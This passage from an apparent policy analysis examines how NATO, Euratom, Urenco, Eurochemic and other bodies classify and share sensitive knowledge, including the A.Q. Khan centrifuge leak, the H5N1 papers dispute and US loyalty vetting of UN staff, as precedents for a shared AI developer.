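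Members keep much other information from NATO entirely. In 1984 a CIA researcher called NATO and intelligence "a contradiction in terms", according to the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school for senior officers and officials. The college says national services are reluctant to share with the alliance as a whole partly because of political distrust and differing national interests. NATO appointed its first assistant secretary general for intelligence and security only in October 2016.

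In the clearest recent case, some members have offered to carry out offensive cyber operations for the alliance without telling their allies what tools they have or how those tools work. An ally can ask for an enemy's radar network to be disabled for an hour and may get that result without learning which software flaw made it possible. The member with the tool has good reason to keep the flaw secret, since a flaw is easy to repair once known, and any ally that learned of it could use it too. The same would be true of many hazardous AI capabilities. NATO's example suggests that even close allies prefer to use such a capability on each other's behalf without sharing the method.

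### How American rules became NATO's rules

NATO opened its archives in 1999 and has since released thousands of documents, according to *Archives and the Atlantic Pact*, from the International Council on Archives. A few years after the archives opened, Alasdair Roberts, then a professor of public administration at Syracuse University, used these records to trace the origins of NATO's security policy. He concluded that American military planners played the leading role when NATO wrote the policy between 1953 and 1955, and sometimes overrode civilian officials in other governments who thought the standards excessive.

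The larger powers took charge of security early on. An undated plan from NATO's first years, which the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, has released, gave a committee of French, British and American representatives the job of supervising security throughout the alliance. The committee could call on other members for help, but it needed the Council's approval for policies that affected all of NATO.

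Roberts argues that the political mood in Washington shaped what American planners asked of NATO. In 1954 Senator Joseph McCarthy was holding hearings on supposed communists in the US Army, and the government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. President Eisenhower's administration wanted to look strict, and it boasted that more than 2,000 federal employees had already lost their jobs under new loyalty rules.

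Britain's experience is his best evidence. For several years British officials resisted positive vetting, which meant actively investigating a person's background and character. They found American methods distasteful, doubted that they worked, and preferred lighter checks backed by tougher criminal penalties for leaks. They gave way in 1952, a year after two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, defected to the Soviet Union. The United States had made it clear that Britain would get no information about the development and deployment of nuclear weapons without positive vetting. The British government admitted that the new policy was "alien to our traditional practices". The United States could bring about this change without outvoting anyone because it had information that Britain badly wanted.

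Smaller members objected to the policy as a whole. Canada feared that NATO's security bureau would start to shape national policies. Denmark complained that the alliance was making rules for information unrelated to NATO, and Italy foresaw constitutional difficulties. The Council still adopted the policy in March 1955 without narrowing its scope.

Norway and Denmark also tried to simplify the grades. In January 1955 Norway proposed dropping Restricted, the lowest grade, because its vague definition would cause confusion. Most other members disagreed, and Norway withdrew the proposal "for the sake of unity". Denmark tried again in October 1957, arguing that the system encouraged officials to classify too much, and a majority again refused. When Roberts wrote, NATO was still withholding the record of the 1958 meeting that rejected the Danish plan.

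These defeats are weaker evidence of American control than the British case, since most members opposed the change and Roberts does not show that Washington persuaded them to. They do show how hard it is to loosen a shared secrecy rule once members have adopted it. Overclassification does little harm to each government, and no government wants to be blamed for a leak after arguing for less security.

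### New members and their secrecy laws

In 1999 NATO told countries seeking membership that they would need sufficient safeguards for its most sensitive information. Roberts found that by November 2002 ten countries in Central and Eastern Europe had laws giving the public a right to government information, but eleven had laws on state secrets, several of them hastily drafted. In Bulgaria, legislators from several parties challenged the secrecy law in court. Slovakia's new security agency planned to examine the political and religious affiliations and extramarital affairs of applicants for security clearance.

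Romania's access-to-information law took effect in December 2001, and the country passed a broad secrecy law the following April. A Bucharest newspaper reported that Constantin Raicu, a colonel in the Romanian intelligence service, had rushed in to tell a Senate committee that NATO might criticize Romania if the secrecy bill did not pass by April 16. The senators approved it quickly.

Roberts blames NATO's policy for much of this, but he also says governments may have used the alliance as a pretext. The Romanian story fits both explanations. NATO wanted protection for its secrets, and the 1964 edition of its policy set standards for sensitive information throughout a member's government. But the colonel who delivered the warning was in charge of protecting state secrets, so he had his own reasons to want a strict law. NATO would not let the public read its policy, so Romanian journalists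 and most legislators could not find out whether it required what he wanted.

NATO's rules also spread to the European Union. In July 2000 the EU's Council agreed to follow NATO's security policy so that it could cooperate with the alliance, and the next month it excluded many classified documents from public access. In March 2001 it adopted new security regulations that closely copied NATO's. This is largely why the EU's 2013 rules have similar classification grades and also require the originator's consent.

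### The argument for common standards

Defenders of the system can answer that no government will share a secret with an ally that doesn't protect it. Once every member has a copy of a document, it is only as secure as the least careful office that holds one. According to the 1964 policy, its scope was wide because members had to be sure that they all protected secrets that mattered to all of them to a common standard. Canada's justice minister made a similar argument to parliament in 2001, saying that allies would stop providing information unless Canada could guarantee its confidentiality.

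Common rules also save much negotiation. Without them, each pair of NATO's 32 members would have to agree on standards separately, which would take 496 agreements (32 × 31 ÷ 2). A small state would probably get worse terms in many of these than it gets from one text that binds every member.

This argument convincingly supports shared rules on vetting, storage and inspection, and the British episode strengthens it, because the United States would not share secrets without such rules. The argument does little to justify a vague lowest grade of classification, which Norway was surely right to question. It also does not explain why citizens of member states could not read an unclassified policy that affected their chances of government employment. Common standards did not always lead to much sharing either, since intelligence services followed them and still held back their best material.

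Roberts acknowledged that his picture of the current policy was largely speculative, because NATO had released almost nothing written after 1964 and he could not see the June 2002 revision. Much of what he could not see is now public, including the 1970s edition and the 2020 policy. The later texts confirm most of what he inferred about originators and need-to-know, and they weaken his complaint that citizens cannot read the rules. His complaint that the public has no part in writing them still holds, because the Security Committee drafts them in private.

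## How does Euratom decide which research results are secret?

NATO's rules mostly protect secrets that its members already had. Euratom's founders also had to plan for discoveries in the organization's own jointly funded laboratories that one member state might want to keep secret. The security articles of their 1957 treaty are still in force, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), and cover both the results of Euratom's own research and secret inventions that members report to it. A shared AI developer would have both kinds of secret, which makes Euratom its closest legal precedent.

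Euratom normally shares what it learns. Its tasks include spreading technical information, and Articles 12 and 13 of the treaty entitle members and their companies to licenses for its patents and to its other findings. Article 24 makes an exception for research results whose disclosure is "liable to harm the defence interests of one or more Member States". The exception covers only harm to defense, so a shared AI developer with the same wording in its treaty would struggle to keep secret a very effective method of bank fraud that it discovered.

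### One state against five

In 1960 Euratom had six members: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Suppose its chemists had found a cheaper way to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel that year. Power companies could have used the method, and so could anyone making a bomb.

On March 1 the Commission, Euratom's executive, decides that publishing the method could harm a member's defense and provisionally grades it Confidential. The Commission must immediately send the information to all six governments, which must protect it at that grade. The governments then have three months to tell the Commission whether they want to keep, change or remove the grade.

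By June 1, France has asked for Secret and the other five members have asked for no grade. The method becomes Secret because, under Article 24, the highest grade that any member requests applies. The Commission cannot count votes or settle on a compromise, so it only notifies the members of the result. A request from Luxembourg alone would have had the same effect. The method would have become public only if all six had asked for no grade.

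After that, only the Council, where each member state has a seat, can change or remove the grade, and it must do so unanimously. The Commission or any member state can ask it to do so at any time. France can therefore keep the method secret for as long as it likes, but it cannot release the method alone. If France no longer wants secrecy in 1965, Italy can block the release, even though Italy wanted no secrecy in 1960.

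This lopsided rule has good reasons behind it. Publishing a method is irreversible, so it is safer to start with secrecy, which the members can lift later. A government with a weapons program would also be unlikely to pool its research if five neighbors could vote to publish something that hurt it. But the treaty makes later publication difficult, and it does not require a member to justify the grade it requests, so a state could claim to be protecting its defense when it was really protecting its reactor industry.

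The rule also becomes stricter as an organization grows. If each member independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting a given result kept secret, the chance that at least one of n members would ask is 1 − (0.9)ⁿ, or about 47 percent for six members and 94 percent for Euratom's present 27. In practice, governments consult each other and often share the same worries, so the increase would be smaller.

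Article 24 leaves some gaps. The process starts only when the Commission thinks a result might do harm, and a member that disagrees with a decision not to grade a result has no clear way to start it. The article does not cover what happens if a government fails to reply within three months, and it sets no expiry date for grades.

### What members can still do with a graded result

The other five governments already have the method, so France gains no monopoly by demanding secrecy. The Commission may also give graded information to a company through the government of the country where the company operates, or directly to a Joint Undertaking, a body Euratom sets up for a large project, such as the one that built the joint fusion machine at Culham. A member may pass unpatented graded findings to companies on its territory, as long as it tells the Commission.

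Each member state can also require the Commission to license a graded invention that Euratom owns, either for the state's own needs or for those of a company on its territory. A German firm could therefore build a plant that used a secret Euratom process if it followed the security rules.

This sensibly protects the partners of a state that demands secrecy, since they can still use what they paid for. It works badly for knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands. If the joint grid laboratory had Euratom's rules, all six governments would receive the commands that destroy transformers before any of them had said who should have them. Article 24 keeps a result from outsiders and competitors but was not designed to keep the number of holders small.

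### Patents and the cost of secrecy

Articles 25 to 27 deal with patents. Members normally tell the Commission about patent applications on nuclear subjects filed in their countries. If a Dutch company applies to patent a very quiet pump for power reactors, and the Dutch defense ministry realizes that it would suit a submarine, the Netherlands can tell the Commission what security grade the invention needs and must estimate how long it will need that grade.

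The highest-grade rule does not apply here. The Commission and the other members must protect the invention at the grade the Netherlands has chosen. This is close to NATO's originator control. The Netherlands must also consent before the Commission passes the details on, though it may refuse only for defense reasons. Refusing because a French competitor might benefit would be unlawful, but the article provides no test for telling that motive from a defense one. Only a unanimous Council can change the grade, so the Dutch government would have to agree.

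Even when others are allowed to see the invention, they can use it only if the company agrees or they get a compulsory license under the treaty.

The Netherlands cannot stop the company from applying for matching patents in other member states, where the authorities must keep the applications secret. All members must consent before an application containing information graded under Article 24 can be filed in a non-member country, but a government that does not respond within six months of the Commission sending it the information is treated as having agreed. A similar deadline in the grading procedure would have removed one of the gaps in Article 24.

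If the Dutch company loses sales because of secrecy, it can claim compensation under national law from the state that asked for the grade. States that secure a higher grade, a longer period of secrecy or a ban on filing applications outside Euratom are also liable, jointly if there are several. This gives a state's finance ministry a reason to question its defense ministry's requests.

Euratom itself may not claim compensation. A state that demands secrecy for a company's invention may therefore have to pay compensation, but a state that demands it for one of Euratom's own results owes the organization nothing, however much the research cost. A shared developer's most valuable results would be its own, so Article 27 would not cover the most important case.

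### The 1958 regulation

Article 24 needed detailed rules to make it work. The Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) supplied them in July 1958, and they bind every member state directly. There are four grades, which depend on how much disclosure would hurt the defense interests of at least one member:

| Grade | Effect of disclosure on a member's defense interests |
|---|---|
| Eura-Top Secret | Extremely serious consequences |
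| Eura-Secret | Serious consequences |
| Eura-Confidential | Harm |
| Eura-Restricted | Some effect, but needing less protection than Confidential |

Officials may grade information only as far as strictly necessary, and they must judge a document by its contents rather than its general subject. A harmless memo about a secret project can therefore stay open. The Commission and the national authorities also keep a list of the kinds of information that must be graded, which gives members some influence before a result reaches the Commission.

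However, secrecy can spread, because documents about research or production based on a graded document take the same grade. If chemists used the secret plutonium method to develop a better test for impurities, their reports would start as Secret, even if the test were useless to a bomb maker. In a field where each result builds on the last, a few early decisions could make a lot of later work secret.

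A Security Bureau under the Commission coordinates the system and supervises security in Euratom's own institutions and laboratories. It can ask national authorities to check security on their territory or, if it thinks this necessary, carry out checks jointly with them, so it could not inspect a French laboratory without French officials. Nobody may copy a Top Secret document about Euratom's own research without the Bureau's consent. If information graded Confidential or higher seems to have reached an unauthorized person, the Bureau or the national authorities must establish the facts, and all the members must be told of any confirmed breach.

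Article 194 of the Euratom treaty requires people who learn Euratom's secrets to keep them even after they leave their jobs. The security officer must warn them that a breach may also be a crime against state security.

The Bureau decides which Euratom officials may see graded information, but it relies on their home governments to investigate them. If an Italian physicist joins a Euratom laboratory after four years in Belgium, the Bureau sends Italy her personal details for the past ten years, including information about her family. Italy investigates her under its own rules and asks Belgium to help. Italy then tells the Bureau whether it objects to her seeing information of a given grade.

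The Bureau must refuse her access if Italy's opinion is unfavorable, and can still refuse after a favorable opinion if it sees a serious reason. She therefore needs the agreement of both. If doubts arise later, Italy reviews its opinion and can have her access suspended. Without authorization, she could still read Restricted documents, but she might not be able to do her job.

Under the regulation, Italy does not have to tell the Bureau why it objects, and neither the Commission nor the other members can overturn the objection. The Council may make exceptions to screening, but doing so here would risk offending the Italian government. NATO members have much the same power over their own nationals.

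If a person is not a citizen of any member state, the member state where they live screens them. This mattered little for a European nuclear body in 1958. But a shared AI developer that recruited worldwide would have many such employees, most of them living near its main site, and under Euratom's rule the host state could exclude any of them.

### Where the treaty stops

Euratom's members have also disagreed about whether the treaty covers their military nuclear work. The main case concerned Jason, a small training reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. When Britain dismantled it, the Commission invoked Article 37 of the treaty to demand information about the radioactive waste, and Britain refused.

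The Commission argued that radiation is equally dangerous to the public whether it comes from a civil or a military site. Britain, with France's support, replied that the treaty dealt only with civil uses of nuclear energy. Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, who advised the judges, mostly sided with the Commission. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he thought governments should hand over such data unless doing so would compromise essential national security interests.

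The European Court of Justice ruled for Britain in April 2005. *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2005), a case summary on the UN-backed environmental law portal InforMEA, records that the ruling put military installations outside the Euratom treaty. The judges relied mainly on a comparison with the treaty creating the European Economic Community, which the same states had signed on the same day in 1957 and which contained special exemptions for national defense. The Euratom treaty had no similar exemptions, and the summary explains that the court took this to mean its drafters had never intended it to cover military activities.

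English judges had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier case about nuclear weapons sites. According to the property magazine Estates Gazette, they found it striking that the treaty's preamble and list of tasks did not mention nuclear weapons. The Commission rejected the first English judgment in September 2001, and the British government told parliament that December that its position had not changed (Hansard, 2001).

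Neither dispute was about Article 24, and the European court's argument fits a little awkwardly with an article meant to protect members' defense interests. The most natural way to reconcile them is to read Article 24 as covering civil research that turns out to matter for defense. Euratom could grade its chemists' plutonium method because they found it while working on power reactors. If France then used the method in its weapons program, the treaty would not cover that program, and Euratom would probably have no right to ask what France was doing with the method.

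The distinction between civilian and military uses was workable for reactors because power stations and naval bases are different places with different owners. It would be harder to apply to an AI model, because the same model could find flaws in a hospital's computers and in an enemy's.

### How much members have used the rules

There is little public evidence of how often Euratom has graded its research, partly because the European Communities' archive rules, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, barred the public from documents graded under the 1958 regulation unless they had been declassified. This makes it difficult for historians to count the documents, let alone find out which government asked for each grade.

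There is only indirect evidence of how much research Euratom classified. In the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 19 March 2001 adopting the Council's security regulations* (2001), ministers said they expected most EU information graded Confidential or above to concern security and defense policy. This suggests nuclear research was not a large source of secrets by then, but it is weak evidence about the 1960s. The court rulings support the same conclusion. France and Britain kept their weapons work outside Euratom, so Euratom probably never had the authority to classify the research most likely to need a high grade.

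The highest-grade rule is therefore well established in law, but there is little evidence of how it works under pressure. It may have caused no trouble because members used it sparingly, or because they didn't share any work worth arguing about. If the second explanation is right, a shared AI developer could not assume it would avoid trouble too, since its members would be pooling the kind of work that Euratom's members seem to have kept to themselves.

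EU lawmakers have repeatedly left the 1958 rules unchanged when writing new ones. An earlier proposal for common security measures, published by Statewatch as *Commission proposal on security measures applicable to classified information*, excluded information covered by those rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed a single information security law for all EU institutions. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022), the law would apply to ordinary information about Euratom's activities but not to Euratom's classified information. The rule on the highest grade would remain in any case, because it is in the treaty.

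The 2022 proposal was still not law in the autumn of 2026. Most of the public argument has been about ordinary documents. In late 2025, the journalist Nikolaj Nielsen reported in *Secrecy Tracker* that the proposal would extend a need-to-know test to routine working papers, and that some members of the European Parliament had submitted amendments to remove the test. France and the Netherlands had also warned against the restrictions on unclassified information. The Commission answers that the EU handles more sensitive material than before and faces growing threats to it. Lena Düpont, who leads the Parliament's work on the proposal, broadly agrees but wants to protect public access to unclassified information.

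Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position in June 2026, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union* (2026). National governments were rewriting the text chapter by chapter in the security committee of the Council of the European Union. The Council circulated another draft of the rules for classified contracts on September 17, for a meeting on September 29.

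The negotiations have themselves led to a dispute over secrecy. According to correspondence in the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2026), someone asked for the working papers on the proposal in April 2026, and officials released most of them but withheld Romania's comments on the rules for vetting staff. The officials had consulted Romania and argued that releasing its comments could make agreement harder. The applicant appealed, pointing out that the EU's ordinary access law allows a member state to ask for secrecy but gives it no veto over release. Member states do have a veto under Article 24 of the Euratom treaty.

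## What happened when states pooled dangerous knowledge?

Euratom's members seem to have kept their most dangerous work in national programs, so its history is little evidence of whether states can keep shared secrets. Two European nuclear companies, Urenco and Eurochemic, are more useful cases because their member governments did pool knowledge that could help someone make a bomb. Urenco's members meant to keep that knowledge secret, but some of it leaked, while Eurochemic was meant for members to teach it to one another. In a third case, in 2011 and 2012, scientists and officials tried to find a way to share dangerous details of influenza research with a few people but failed.

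### The Treaty of Almelo

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, and uranium enriched much further can be used in a bomb. By 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. On March 4 of that year they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to pool their efforts, which led to the company Urenco. An expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed Urenco's history in 2005 and concluded that the main motive for pooling was commercial. Each country could have supplied its own reactors, but not at a competitive price.

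The three governments signed the Dutch government's *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970) on the same day as the main treaty. It took effect at once and let them exchange classified data before the main treaty came into force in July 1971.

The main treaty, published as the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives a Joint Committee the final say on secrecy. Each government has one representative and one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee also approves the sites of major plants and any transfer of the technology outside the three countries. The company must obey the committee's directives.

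Each state kept control over the classification grade of any secret it brought to the project. The committee gave directions for secrets that the project produced, under a common classification policy. All three governments therefore had to agree on those directions, whereas at Euratom one member's request is enough to impose the highest grade.

Each government named an agency to enforce the rules on its own territory. The committee could demand reports from these agencies, but the treaty gave it no inspectors. If a joint secret leaked, the committee had to be told without delay, but only the state where the leak happened could investigate it as a crime and prosecute. The other two could offer evidence and learn the outcome.

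### Khan's access

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, joined the Amsterdam firm FDO, a subcontractor on the Dutch side of Urenco, in 1972. *Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of articles on Khan, summarizes a British government file on what he saw there. According to the file, his employers gave him Secret documents about the project because of a misunderstanding, although he was cleared only for Restricted. The file also records, inconsistently, that he was cleared for Secret. In either case, nobody told the Joint Committee, which had to approve any national of a fourth country who worked on the project. The responsible security officer later had to retire.

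Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He also spent several days in a part of Urenco's Dutch site known as the "brain box", and people saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help, according to the Nuclear Museum. His employers took him off centrifuge work in 1975 after hearing of his colleagues' suspicions, and he returned to Pakistan that December. He kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, and he could still visit the Netherlands because officials did not grasp how serious the affair was until 1979.

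The legal case that Khan stole secrets was weaker than the usual account suggests. According to *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, on the Dutch history site Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch government working group could not prove that he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, and he won on appeal. But a secret official report from July 1979, which journalists revealed in 2005, had found that he could have copied a design that was then very advanced.

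Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its bombs, and the technology spread further. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, Dutch ministers told parliament that centrifuge technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea, but they did not know how.

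Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said many years later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. His account is one politician's memory of a secret conversation. If he was right, the Dutch made a decision that affected all three partners at the request of a government outside the treaty.

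Pooling made the loss worse in at least one way. A Dutch subcontractor had the German design only because the partners were sharing, and it needed a translator because the partners worked in different languages. But the Netherlands had its own centrifuge program before the treaty, so Khan might have learned a lot even without pooling.

*Part 1* puts most of the blame on Dutch security. That seems fair on the facts given, though the file is British and British officials had an obvious interest in blaming the Dutch. The article's more interesting point is that officials assumed anyone with a security clearance could safely see the designs, even though clearance checks were not meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan seems to have had no plan to spy when he arrived. His loyalties became important after India's nuclear test, but nobody was reviewing them.

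Urenco's veto did work in a dispute between governments. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Urenco's enriched uranium to Brazil without restricting what Brazil did with the plutonium the fuel would produce. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman, 2004) describes how the Dutch objected and West Germany had to negotiate a new condition that any plutonium go into international storage. A large export contract has to come before the committee, but a translator's access, which should have come before it too, depended on one security officer in the Netherlands.

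Pakistan still needed factories and years of work to use what Khan took, but someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only computers.

### Selling the machine and keeping the design

Eurodif, a rival French-led company, shared much less. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for one enrichment plant in France and received fuel in proportion to their investment. Only France held the sensitive technology. The other four had a secure supply without learning how to enrich uranium, which is why Scheinman and the IAEA considered Eurodif the better model for preventing the spread of weapons.

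The partners gave up a lot in return. When the plant needed replacing, they had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the new technology because they could not see enough to make their own. Their influence also shrank. Italy had committed to more fuel than it could use, and in 1980 the French partner agreed to buy part of Italy's share, which raised France's from 42 to 51 percent.

Iran's case shows that this design could not protect against leaks from a less careful consortium. As a partner in Eurodif, Iran received no sensitive technology, and none apparently leaked to it. But it later bought centrifuge technology from Khan, who had learned it at a company Iran had never joined.

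Urenco moved toward the Eurodif approach when it took on new partners. In July 1992, its three governments signed an agreement with the United States to allow a plant there that used their process. The agreement, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), set conditions for moving classified information into the country. When the French company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace the old Eurodif plant, it formed a joint venture with Urenco to design and build them, under a treaty that took effect in July 2006.

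That treaty, the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), separates owning the technology from knowing it. Areva may have as many machines as it certifies it needs, but the four governments must ensure that no shareholder gains access to classified information through its shares. Areva can therefore run a plant of centrifuges it does not know how to make, an arrangement people in the industry call a "black box". A committee of the four governments, again deciding unanimously, supervises the venture. France also accepted IAEA inspections and promised that its plant would not make uranium for weapons.

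The black box was easier to agree on because France already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment technology. The arrangement also did not shut out the French state, whose national agency helps to enforce the secrecy rules. A country that wanted the technology for itself might refuse such terms, or accept them and try to open the box.

Since 1993 Urenco has divided its work among three countries, which acts as another safeguard, though its managers may not have intended it as one. It designs plants in Britain, makes centrifuges in the Netherlands and does centrifuge research in Germany. A state may leave the treaty on a year's notice. The IAEA's experts thought a state that left could keep its existing plant running but would struggle to make new machines by itself.

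### Eurochemic's school for reprocessing

In December 1957 thirteen European governments agreed to set up Eurochemic, a company at Mol in Belgium, to learn reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Only France had any experience with it. Eurochemic trained many specialists, and from 1966 it ran a plant that processed fuel from its members' reactors, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996). The plant stopped operating around the end of 1974.

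Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had run the international relations of France's atomic energy commission, recalled that pooling the technology had seemed "highly desirable" at the time and had caused no political difficulties. By the time he wrote, governments considered it one of the most sensitive operations in the nuclear industry. Goldschmidt (1978), in *International Co-operation in the Nuclear Field*, was more troubled by the company's finances. Shareholders did not have to help cover its growing deficits, and those who refused still received the technical information. Once the company existed to provide knowledge, members could do little to withhold it from a partner.

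There is little evidence that Eurochemic helped anyone build a bomb. France was the only member that made nuclear weapons, and it had brought the knowledge with it. Sweden and Switzerland both considered a bomb in those years but gave up the idea. Training at Mol evidently did not push them into building one, though it may have made the option look more realistic.

The most suggestive link is with Pakistan, which reportedly sent three nuclear specialists to Mol in March 1973 for training and to help design a small reprocessing plant. Their host was Belgonucléaire, a Belgian engineering company, not Eurochemic. Belgian engineers may well have learned part of what they taught from Eurochemic, the joint project next door, but proximity alone does not prove it.

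Much of the knowledge was also available elsewhere. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, governments had lifted the secrecy around most civil nuclear science, apart from enrichment. Scheinman points out that reprocessing uses fairly conventional industrial methods and was much more widely known than enrichment. Eurochemic probably added practical experience, the part of a technology that is hardest to learn from journals and hardest for historians to trace.

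So the openness did no proven harm, but it could not be reversed, and the judgment behind it lasted less than twenty years. Scheinman thought it unfair to call Eurochemic a failure, because it did what its founders asked. He also thought it a poor model for anyone trying to limit the spread of weapons, and nothing in its later history contradicts him.

### The influenza papers

The H5N1 dispute concerned two papers, submitted in 2011, about changes that could let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam wrote one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote the other. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. The researchers, the journals Science and Nature, and the reviewers held the details. The dispute involved no pooled company and no classified files.

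In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, but it could not compel them to do so. The editor of Science replied that his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a clear plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Public health laboratories might need those details to recognize a dangerous strain. In January, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted a year.

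The plan for limited access never appeared. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers, journal editors, funders and influenza experts from several countries. They saw the appeal of limited access but could not say who would keep the details, who would qualify to read them, or who would enforce the conditions, and they doubted that anyone could settle these questions quickly. Most favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

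Fouchier had worked with a virus from Indonesia, and only the previous May the organization's members had agreed on a framework for sharing influenza viruses and the benefits of studying them. A scheme that let American officials decide whether Indonesian scientists could read the results would have been hard to defend as fair. American export controls and freedom-of-information rules also made it difficult for the government to share unpublished research with only selected people.

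The advisory board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Members had heard that the work could help surveillance and was less immediately useful to an attacker than they had feared, and they knew there was no practical way to restrict it. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get this result. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier apply for an export license before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted it in April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

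Nobody is known to have misused either paper. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because attacks of this kind are rare and difficult, and there would probably have been no known misuse even if publication had been a mistake. The process is easier to criticize than the decision. The board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one, because nobody had set up a way to share such work with a limited group before it was needed. NATO or Euratom could at least have stored the papers securely and checked who was cleared to read them, although neither has many virologists in countries where bird flu is common.

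### Whether protecting secrets helps an organization

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson test whether an organization gains from being able to keep secrets. They begin with a government whose spies have found that another state is breaking a treaty. The government wants to report the violation but fears exposing its sources. An organization that can use such intelligence without spreading it should therefore receive more of it and catch more violators.

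Carnegie and Carson's main case is the IAEA. In the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's weapons program they had missed, the agency began to accept intelligence from member states and to protect it better. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on when states had given the agency intelligence, and compared the record before and after these reforms. They also examined all known cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons. After the reforms, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

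Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes trials, trade disputes and foreign investment, using statistics, archives and interviews. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could promise governments that it would not disclose their confidential material without their consent. In trade and investment, the secrets often belong to companies, which fear that evidence about their costs or contracts will reach competitors.

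The IAEA result is plausible, but the comparison does not establish the cause. The agency changed its handling of intelligence just as the Cold War ended, and it gained wider inspection powers later in the decade. Either the end of the Cold War or the new powers could have reduced the number of suspected facilities. The shock of Iraq might also have persuaded governments to share more even if the agency had handled intelligence as before. Data on secret sharing are bound to be incomplete, since they cover only what governments or officials have revealed.

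Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a political drawback. States with large intelligence services, above all the United States, can influence which violations an organization pursues by choosing what to reveal. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, though the organization sometimes can. In March 2003, the IAEA announced that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

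Carnegie and Carson also studied a different kind of secret from Urenco's. A government that tips off inspectors about a hidden plant wants them to act on the information, and it loses a source if the information leaks. Sharing a centrifuge design gives partners the means to build one, and a leak can help an outsider make nuclear weapons. Better protection should encourage both kinds of sharing, but Carnegie and Carson measured only the sharing of tips with inspectors.

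## How has one member's security service gained control over a shared body?

A state with good spies can influence an organization by choosing what to tell it. Its security service can also investigate the organization's staff, supply its equipment, or exploit its presence on the state's territory. Most of the well-documented cases involve the United States, partly because American courts, newspapers and former officials have revealed them. They show how a government can gain more power over a shared body, or learn more from it, than its formal position allows, though none was a complete takeover.

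### People

In January 1953, President Truman's *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953) required loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the United Nations or had applied for jobs there. The order also covers other organizations to which the United States belongs, if the heads of those organizations agree. That June, President Eisenhower added a board to hear the cases.

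If an American economist applied for a permanent UN post, the UN would send her name to the State Department. Officials would search the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies. If they found anything derogatory, the FBI would investigate fully and send its report to the loyalty board of at least three members. The board had to give her a written statement of the allegations, in as much detail as security allowed. It also had to offer her a hearing, where she could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine those against her. The board then decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about her loyalty to the US government, and the State Department sent the board's opinion to the UN Secretary-General.

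The opinion was only advisory, so the Secretary-General formally kept the final say. In one respect the process was fairer than NATO's, under which a government could withdraw a national's clearance without explaining why. Some kind of warning system was also reasonable, because a government with good evidence that one of its citizens at the UN is a spy should be able to tell the UN.

American officials also wanted information that would help remove existing staff. Franklin (1953), in *Memorandum for the Files*, recorded a meeting that August between the State Department and the new board. George Ingram, the department's director of international administration, said tribunals had made it hard to dismiss existing staff, so any information about "extreme political activity" would help the Secretary-General in "getting rid of undesirable Americans". The department then declined to help the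 board choose what to send, because it wanted only to pass the information on.

Applicants were easier to block than staff. Ingram pointed out that if the Secretary-General received damaging information early, he could choose someone else, and the investigation might be cancelled. The board agreed to share unfinished findings more freely about applicants than about staff. An applicant could therefore lose a job before getting the hearing promised in the order.

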